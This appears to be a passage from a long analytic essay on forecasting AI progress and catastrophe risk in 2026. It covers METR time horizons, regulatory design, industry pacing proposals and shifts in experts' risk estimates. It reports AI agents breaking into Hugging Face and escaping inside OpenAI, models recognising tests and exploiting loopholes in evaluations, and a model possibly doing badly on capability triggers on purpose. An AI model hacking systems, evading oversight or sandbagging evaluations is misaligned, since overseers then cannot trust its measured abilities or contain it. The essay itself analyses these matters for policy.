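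Some of these jumps can be explained by steady improvement on the parts of a task. For example, to add correctly, a model has to get every digit of the answer right. If it gets each of three digits right 20% of the time, it gets the whole answer right only 0.8% of the time. At 43% per digit it gets 8% of answers right, and at 93% per digit it gets 80%. Someone who had tracked accuracy on single digits would have seen steady improvement and might have predicted the jump.

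That only works for people who know what to track. Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no such model should do. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used for this purpose. The model also showed a similar racial bias. Nobody would have found this ability without thinking to test for it. In the researchers' experience, abrupt jumps affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

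Governments need to know about specific abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving overseers. Suppose 20 abilities would each require a new safeguard, and each has a 5% chance of appearing unexpectedly in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one appears unexpectedly that year is 64%, even if average progress is exactly on trend.

### Measuring what has already arrived

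A government that can't forecast AI abilities could try to measure them as they appear. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report for METR, says that measuring them is getting harder too. METR had just extended its time horizons to longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information for its figures, reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

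One difficulty is that test-makers run out of hard tasks. As Ho and colleagues explain, a benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both score near zero or near 100%, and models now pass quickly through the range in between. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, making the longest tasks ten times as long keeps the set useful for only one more year, and timing people on those tasks means paying for about ten times as much work. In 2024, many academics were already shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost $100,000, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

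The human times are also uncertain. Cotra notes that METR more often had to guess them for long tasks, which added to the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data therefore seem to be a much better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how capable it is. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

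Work that requires judgment is harder still to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on the new tasks, one of which was to design an evaluation for METR. METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful. Yet they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can be passable without being worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. Those tasks include much of what an AI would have to do to take over AI research.

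Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Evaluations can also overstate what models can do. Naam found far shorter horizons in companies' internal data than benchmark scores implied.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Fast progress makes the dilemma worse because collecting and assessing evidence still takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, came out in February but covers only evidence published before December 2025. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, year-old evidence describes systems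 that could only do tasks a tenth as long as those today's systems can do.

AI companies faced a version of the dilemma in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models with extra safeguards because of the information the models could provide about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous.

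Acting on a possible danger makes sense when the precaution itself does little harm. Suppose a filter on dangerous requests does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 50 units if the model is dangerous. The filter is worth using if the probability of danger exceeds 2%. A pause in training that does 20 units of harm and would prevent the same 50 is worthwhile only above 40%. Waiting for better evidence is therefore much easier to defend for a pause than for a filter, unless the harm to be prevented is as large as extinction.

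### Surprises that a trend line would have caught

Not every surprise shows that AI is hard to forecast. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than simple extrapolation, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that even their median forecast, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, didn't clearly beat the trend. Extrapolation did well partly because many of the questions, which weren't all about AI, concerned things that change slowly. But if someone could have avoided a surprise by extrapolating from published data, the surprise is mostly evidence about that person's methods, and a government that makes the same mistake can easily correct it.

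Mowshowitz likewise complained that the reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic were overdue. In his view, a doubled pace of progress had "been obviously happening". He also worries that some people have now overreacted and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a serious possibility.

However, following the trend wouldn't have prevented every surprise. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She had allowed for a possible speedup, and her 80th percentile was around 40 hours. By November the leading models had reached about a work week (around 40 hours), though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The trend had implied only about half that. Cotra's forecast was also too low, but results should land at or above a forecaster's 80th percentile a fifth of the time, so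 her miss is little evidence that nobody can forecast AI.

It also matters which trend people extend. A horizon that doubles every seven months, the longer-run rate, grows 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold. People who were surprised because they ignored the trend have little reason to widen their range of forecasts if they now follow it, but they have more reason to if the trend changed. For abilities that nobody had tested, there was no trend to follow.

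### Rules that need less foresight

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes AI won't reach a critical point in 2027, or if it fails when that point comes later. Some kinds of rules meet this standard better than others because their writers need to predict less.

| Rule | What its writers must predict | How a surprise can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date | When the danger will arrive | AI becomes dangerous first |
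| Fixed size threshold | How much compute or revenue a dangerous developer will have | Smaller developers become dangerous |
| Trigger tied to measured capability | Which abilities will matter and how to test for them | Nobody tests for the ability, or the test is wrong |
| Incident reporting | What counts as a warning sign | The first serious incident is the catastrophe |
| Outside evaluators with standing access | Very little | Evaluators find the danger but nobody acts |

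The European Union's AI Act sets fixed dates for its duties on high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At the recent rate, time horizons would grow about 20-fold in the sixteen months between the amendment and the first of those dates. The duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and lending, so the delay has little direct bearing on catastrophe. But a law against catastrophe with a fixed start date would have the same weakness, because the date would not move up if AI progressed faster than expected.

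California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act combine compute thresholds with other kinds of rule. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so more of those models fall below the thresholds. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law's duties will apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Better algorithms don't make a revenue test obsolete, but a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could escape it.

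Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York once its law takes effect in January 2027. Time horizons grow by only about a tenth in 15 days, so even California's deadline is short compared with the pace of progress. Deciding what to report is harder. A rule that covered only harm to outsiders would have missed the escapes inside OpenAI that, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, began two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

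Capability triggers adjust to surprises in timing, but they depend on accurate measurements. At the recent rate, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress, so a trigger set at a particular time horizon could go off four months early or late. A regulator could set it lower to allow for this, but it might then go off as much as nine months early. Another option is a trigger based on the doubling time, which METR's data determine much more precisely. Neither trigger would catch a model that deliberately does badly on the test.

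Outside evaluators need the least foresight because they can investigate whatever turns up. How much the public learns depends on the terms of the evaluators' access. At Anthropic, METR at least had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled what it showed. Evaluators are also scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or skip it, because of limited capacity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes where AI researchers around the world agree, recommends that frontier developers report more of the evidence themselves.

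Such rules are valuable because they shorten the time a government needs to respond. In the example with the wider spread, cutting preparation from three years to one lowers the chance of being unready from 17% to 4%, and the overall risk from 13.4% to 10.8%. That 2.6-point drop is several times the 0.4 points that a four-year miss added. But a government gets this benefit only if its officials have the power to act on a warning and are willing to use it.

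## When alarming progress prompts a response

An advance that shortens timelines may also scare governments and companies into action, such as passing a law, agreeing to slow down or spending more on safety, and any of these could lower the conditional risk. A forecaster who ignores this possibility will overstate how much the advance raises the risk of catastrophe. But people can be alarmed and still do nothing useful, so taking a helpful response for granted will understate it.

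Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% with a strong response and 30% without one, and the chance of a strong response is 20%, so the overall risk is 27%. Faster-than-expected progress then raises both risks by 3 percentage points but also doubles the chance of a strong response to 40%. The overall risk is still 27%. A forecaster who ignored the reaction would have raised the estimate to 30%, and one who assumed that the chance of a strong response would triple would have lowered it to 24%.

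### From the July letter to the White House accord

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked at least one other company. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

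A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, and the total later reached 1,386.

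The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down. In its endorsement, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

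By September, Amodei thought that point had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

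His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, since the other two needed partners. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that technology leaders were split, and that experts feared time to regulate was running out as the midterm elections approached.

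The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which went much further than the companies had. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

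President Trump preferred self-regulation. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

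International action was also limited. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### November's proposals and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases.

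Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Capping pretraining loss, as Jakub Pachocki proposed, would be one way to set such limits. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged that a temporary limit on perplexity (another way of expressing that loss) would help, but less than other proposals. One reason was that developers could game it, for instance with a model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly however capable it was.

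Besides these proposals, Anthropic announced steps it was already taking. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait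 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities in the model by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but kept doing research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the company can then use in the January run. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, the delay would set research back by about two and a half days.

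Measures that apply to every new model, or that cut research directly, do more:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
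| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The first three estimates come from Lifland and the last from Larsen and Dean. The third generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock, using the same group's latest takeoff model, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The delay exceeds the wait because each model arrives later and so delays the next. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind, and this keeps the delay from growing much longer.

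A compute cap slows research immediately, while waiting periods have more of their effect later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say they would ideally combine the two.

At the earlier rough rate, each extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Two and a half days would then lower it by less than a hundredth of a point, stopping all progress for six weeks by about a tenth, Gould and Bostock's 126 days by about a third, and Larsen and Dean's year by one point. Amodei thinks time is much more valuable now that researchers have capable models to study. If a year lowers the risk by ten points, two and a half days lower it by 0.07 points and 126 days by 3.5.

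Some responses can reduce risk without delaying AI progress. Better security might stop a thief from taking the new model's weights, and the 100 employees might make the model better aligned. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that moves compute from its customers to safety research without changing when new capabilities arrive. In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% when the starting risk is higher. The size of the benefit depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, but the result suggests that how companies use their compute could matter more than a few months' delay.

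### How alarm can make things worse

Alarm can also persuade people that AI is too important to leave to others. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recalls that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build advanced AI himself. If a warning creates another serious competitor, the resulting race could outweigh any caution the warning inspires.

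Warnings about AI have not frightened off investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products on the day of the White House accord. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, although Altman said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Public alarm and heavy investment can therefore coexist, though this doesn't show that the warnings attracted money, since rapid progress would have done so anyway.

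People may also get used to each advance. If every alarming event has a 20% chance of producing a strong law, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five events will do so. If each event is only half as likely to produce a law as the one before, that chance falls to 34%. Leicht (2026) instead expects alarm to grow. He predicts in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the speed of progress will eventually frighten people into trying to slow it, and that policymakers will choose a flawed method unless somebody has worked out a good one first.

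*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. That could be a real harm, but a rule can favor large companies and still reduce the risk of catastrophe. The charge matters more to that risk if companies are using weak rules to prevent stronger ones. Some evidence suggests that Amodei is not doing this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing any weakening of companies' legal liability and arguing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

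Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies are asking for too little. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish banks, but METR has no such backing at Anthropic. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public. The later delay in training weakens the suggestion that Anthropic would never give anything up, but it doesn't address enforcement. Amodei himself argues that only a law can make every company comply.

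A law that binds only American companies could help China catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. These arguments are fairly convincing for a slowdown of several months but much weaker for one lasting many years, which would probably require China's agreement.

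### What response would be enough

Fast progress lowers the overall risk through this route only if:

Rise in the probability of a response × reduction in risk from that response > increase in risk from everything else

Suppose everything else adds 3 points. The table shows how much more probable each response would have to become to cancel them.

| Response | Reduction in risk | Rise in probability needed |
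|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait, if a year is worth 1 point | 0.35 points | Impossible |
| 60-day wait, if a year is worth 10 points | 3.5 points | 87 points |
| One-year slowdown, if a year is worth 10 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| Lasting slowdown that includes China | 15 points | 20 points |

The events of 2026 have made modest voluntary measures much more likely, but they have probably raised the chance of the strongest response only a little. If that chance has risen from 20% to 25%, the increase cancels 0.75 of the 3 points. Reducing the effect of bad news by about a quarter therefore seems reasonable, but only for someone whose estimate didn't already include such a reaction.

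The lack of a binding federal law so far is weak evidence that governments won't respond, because Congress rarely acts within five months. Suppose there was a 20% chance of such a law by now if American politicians take the danger seriously and a 5% chance if they don't. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now be 46% confident that politicians take it seriously. If another year of similar alarms passed without a law, that confidence should fall much further, and the expectation of a government response should do less to offset bad news.

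## How risk estimates have moved when progress surprised people

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers before and after a large surprise, first in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2023, after GPT-4. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable was 5% both times.

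The researchers may have been about right, even though a 13-year change in the forecast had no effect on the risk estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the 2023 question about the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question had no deadline, so it concerned eventual risk. An earlier arrival date changes eventual risk only if early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival.

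Even if it is, the change should be small for someone who starts at 5%. At the rough rate of one percentage point a year, their estimate would rise by 13 points over 13 years, but that rate came from people who put the risk near 50%, for whom one point is about a fiftieth of the estimate. With the same proportional adjustment, an estimate of 5% would rise by a tenth of a point a year and reach 6.3% after 13 years, which someone answering in round numbers would still report as 5%.

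The median can also stay the same when some estimates change a lot. Suppose five researchers give estimates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and a year later the last two have risen to 40% and 60%. The median is still 5%, but the average has risen from about 14% to 22%. In the 2023 survey the average was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority of very worried researchers had a large effect on it.

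The two surveys also reached different people, because AI Impacts invited researchers who published in a wider range of places in 2023. It received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. If the added researchers gave lower risk estimates than the original group, they could have hidden an increase within that group. Some researchers may also have concluded from GPT-4 that advanced AI was closer but looked easier to control. The two medians are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

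The dates depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that do every task better than people, even though such machines could presumably do every job. The change between surveys is better evidence than either date, because both surveys used the same wording and the date for full automation also moved earlier, by 48 years.

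### Who answers and what they want

Roughly 20,000 researchers were invited to take the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who already expect disaster. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% and describes efforts to keep the topic from determining who replied. If skeptics declined anyway, the 5% estimate is too high. But they probably declined in both years, which would affect the level of the estimates much more than the change between them.

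A team at University College London got a different result by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers surveyed thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the reverse. AI Impacts notes that the survey's response rate was only 4%.

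The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5%, expect AI to do more good than harm, and still name a likelier harm, such as misinformation, as the greatest worry. The London team ran its poll in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it doesn't show how researchers reacted to the progress since then.

In a November 2026 survey, taken after most of that progress, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. But people can change their views on policy without changing their risk estimates. Someone who has always put the risk at 5% might have opposed a slowdown as premature when advanced AI seemed 20 years away, and might support one now. The result shows that a wish for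 caution is widespread, but we can't infer from it how much risk estimates have moved.

### What 22 forecasters thought would change their minds

Asking people in advance what would change their minds avoids some of these problems. Just after GPT-4 came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a loss of control in which most people stay alive.

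The worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The best question they found for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow their 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 percentage points.

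Individual participants did find questions that mattered more to them. The institute illustrates the strength of such a question with two examples. In each, the event has a 20% chance of happening:

| Participant | Estimate now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

In both rows, today's estimate equals the average of the expected future ones, as it must. The worried person's event is about five times as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one, so seeing it would lower their estimate. The skeptic's event would raise theirs, because it is about 3.5 times as likely if there will be a catastrophe. At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative, but even a strong one would leave the skeptic's estimate below 4%.

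The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research. The skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI that actually sought power, since they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which make up most AI news, were weak for both groups. This fits the earlier reasoning fairly well. Both groups already put about a 90% chance on AI surpassing people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, so news that confirmed it couldn't change either group's risk estimate much.

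But they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The skeptics' estimate for 2100 is therefore tiny partly because they expect AI to take longer to have such effects. Evidence that AI will soon go far beyond human ability could raise that estimate a great deal, although evidence that AI will only match people would not. The increase would be smaller than the 30% suggests, because many outcomes in the wider set would not count as existential catastrophes.

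Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the project, although surprising progress is usually assumed to make people more worried. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. For these three, that attention apparently lowered their estimates by more than the progress itself raised them. The sample is very small, but this is a rare case of people reporting a decrease and giving a reason for it.

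Superforecasters in general have since become somewhat more worried. Their median estimates were higher in the 2026 survey that Robins cites than in its earlier rounds.

### Christiano's shorter deadline

Paul Christiano used to discuss AI takeover as a long-run possibility, but he now warns about the coming year. In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with no time limit. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In early November he said the risk of a takeover within three years was high, and a week later he put the probability for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

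The 22% is an eventual risk and the 10% is a risk by a date, so the lower figure does not show that he has become calmer. Most of the difference between them is due to timelines. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence and his old 22% still applied once it existed, the risk for the year would be about 7%. That is closer to 10% than to 1%, even if he thinks superintelligence is no more dangerous than before.

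The OpenAI board member's AI timelines have shortened far more since early 2022 than he then thought an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal would justify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, as well as METR's findings about Anthropic. Both are evidence about the pace of progress, and METR's findings also bear on takeoff speed.

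Christiano also thinks conditions are bad. If developers go full speed ahead, he puts the risk for the year significantly above 10%. That implies a risk above 30% once superintelligence exists, which is higher than his 2023 estimate of 22%. He told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also says unsophisticated intruders recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that fixing security would take months, possibly six to 12.

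The security problem shows how an earlier date can raise the conditional risk. A year of repairs would be an inconvenience if superintelligence were ten years away, but if it might arrive within a year, companies could still be making the repairs when they most need to keep their models from being stolen. Christiano's change therefore fits the formula, as long as both the date and the conditional risk can vary. We can't tell from his statements about the next one to three years how far his estimate of eventual risk has risen.

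### Hinton, Bengio and repeated surprises

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also cited timelines when they became publicly alarmed in 2023. Hinton said he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May he changed this to 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and came to believe it might take only a few years or decades. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that both signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

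Hinton had a second reason. He had long assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it better, but he came to suspect that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. This affects the conditional risk as well as the date, since it suggests that AI might not stop near human ability. The direction of both men's changes fits the formula, but checking their size would require numerical risk estimates from before and after.

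Stephanie Chan, who signed the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that rapid advances had surprised her every few months in recent years, "no matter how often I update my predictions". If her forecasts had been unbiased, progress should have been slower than she expected about half the time. Six underestimates in a row would then have a probability of 1 in 64 if they were independent. They probably weren't, because one wrong assumption can cause several misses, but that is a reason to correct the assumption.

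Someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress should move their forecast further than the latest result seems to require, until their errors include overestimates too. If they do this, their risk estimate should change in one larger step instead of a series of small ones.

### Where Robins's 14 points came from

Robins's estimate, which rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, is useful because Robins published the inputs. The first section attributed about 2 points to changes in the chain of claims about AI and the rest to a change of method. The method had several parts, and one of them was also a response to AI progress:

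| Step | Estimate after the step |
|---|---|
| Last year's published estimate | 3.4% |
| Remove discounts for past false alarms and for insiders' apparent calm | 7.5% |
| Average with superforecasters, at 80% weight, instead of multiplying by a fixed discount | 8.2% |
| Cut the superforecasters' weight to 60% | 15.5% |
| Update the claims about AI | 17.4% |

The order of the steps affects how much each one appears to contribute. In this order, trusting superforecasters less made the largest difference, about 7 points. One of Robins's reasons for trusting them less was how little chance they had given AI of winning Olympiad gold. The year's progress therefore affected the estimate partly through forecasters' records, and it was responsible for somewhere between 2 and 9 of the 14 points.

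Cutting the weight from 80% to 60% multiplies the odds in favor of Robins's own view by about 2.7. In the comparison of AI experts with superforecasters, one result of average strength justified a factor of 2.8, so the size of the cut is reasonable if skill at forecasting capabilities carries over fully to forecasting harm. If there is only an even chance that it carries over, the weight should fall to about 70%, and the final estimate would be around 13%. Robins also cut the weight because superforecasters have proved themselves only on short-range questions. That was just as true a year earlier, so any increase made for that reason corrects the earlier estimate rather than responding to new evidence.

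Removing the other two discounts was also partly a correction. Robins decided that humanity's survival of earlier predicted disasters is poor evidence, since nobody would be around to record a failure, and that experts' warnings about their own field are a better comparison. But Robins applied last year's discount for insiders because most company leaders and officials seemed unworried, and many of them have since said publicly that they are worried. Some of that 4-point step may therefore be a response to events too.

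The recent incidents both raised and lowered Robins's estimate at different points in the chain of claims. They were partly bad news, but they also made it more plausible that danger would grow gradually, because they were serious enough to attract attention without causing a catastrophe. Robins now gives a 30% chance that people could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over.

### The people who publish their estimates

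Most people who slightly revise a risk estimate never tell anyone. Suppose 1,000 people read the same news. 900 of them raise their estimates by one point, and 9 of those write about it. The other 100 raise theirs by 15 points, and 20 of those write about it. The 29 published accounts would show an average rise of 10.7 points, while the average across all 1,000 readers would be 2.4.

Alarming accounts also spread further. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Axios says got more than 110 million views. Millions of people then learned that AI researchers discuss the probability of extinction. Many of the estimates that circulated were years old, but the attention could easily have made it look as if researchers had suddenly changed their minds.

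Comparing samples of different people can produce the same illusion. At the Harvard event, the audience answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the 5% AI researchers gave in 2023. Progress between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. The organizers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

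The best way to avoid hearing only from people with dramatic changes to report is to ask the same people repeatedly. The three worried forecasters who became calmer after GPT-4 might never have published the change, but the Forecasting Research Institute was asking everyone in its study. The study's participants also expected to learn a great deal from whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. That makes sense if the peers have noticed different evidence. But if ten researchers all raise their estimates because of METR's report on Anthropic, someone who has already accounted for that report should not raise their own estimate ten more times.
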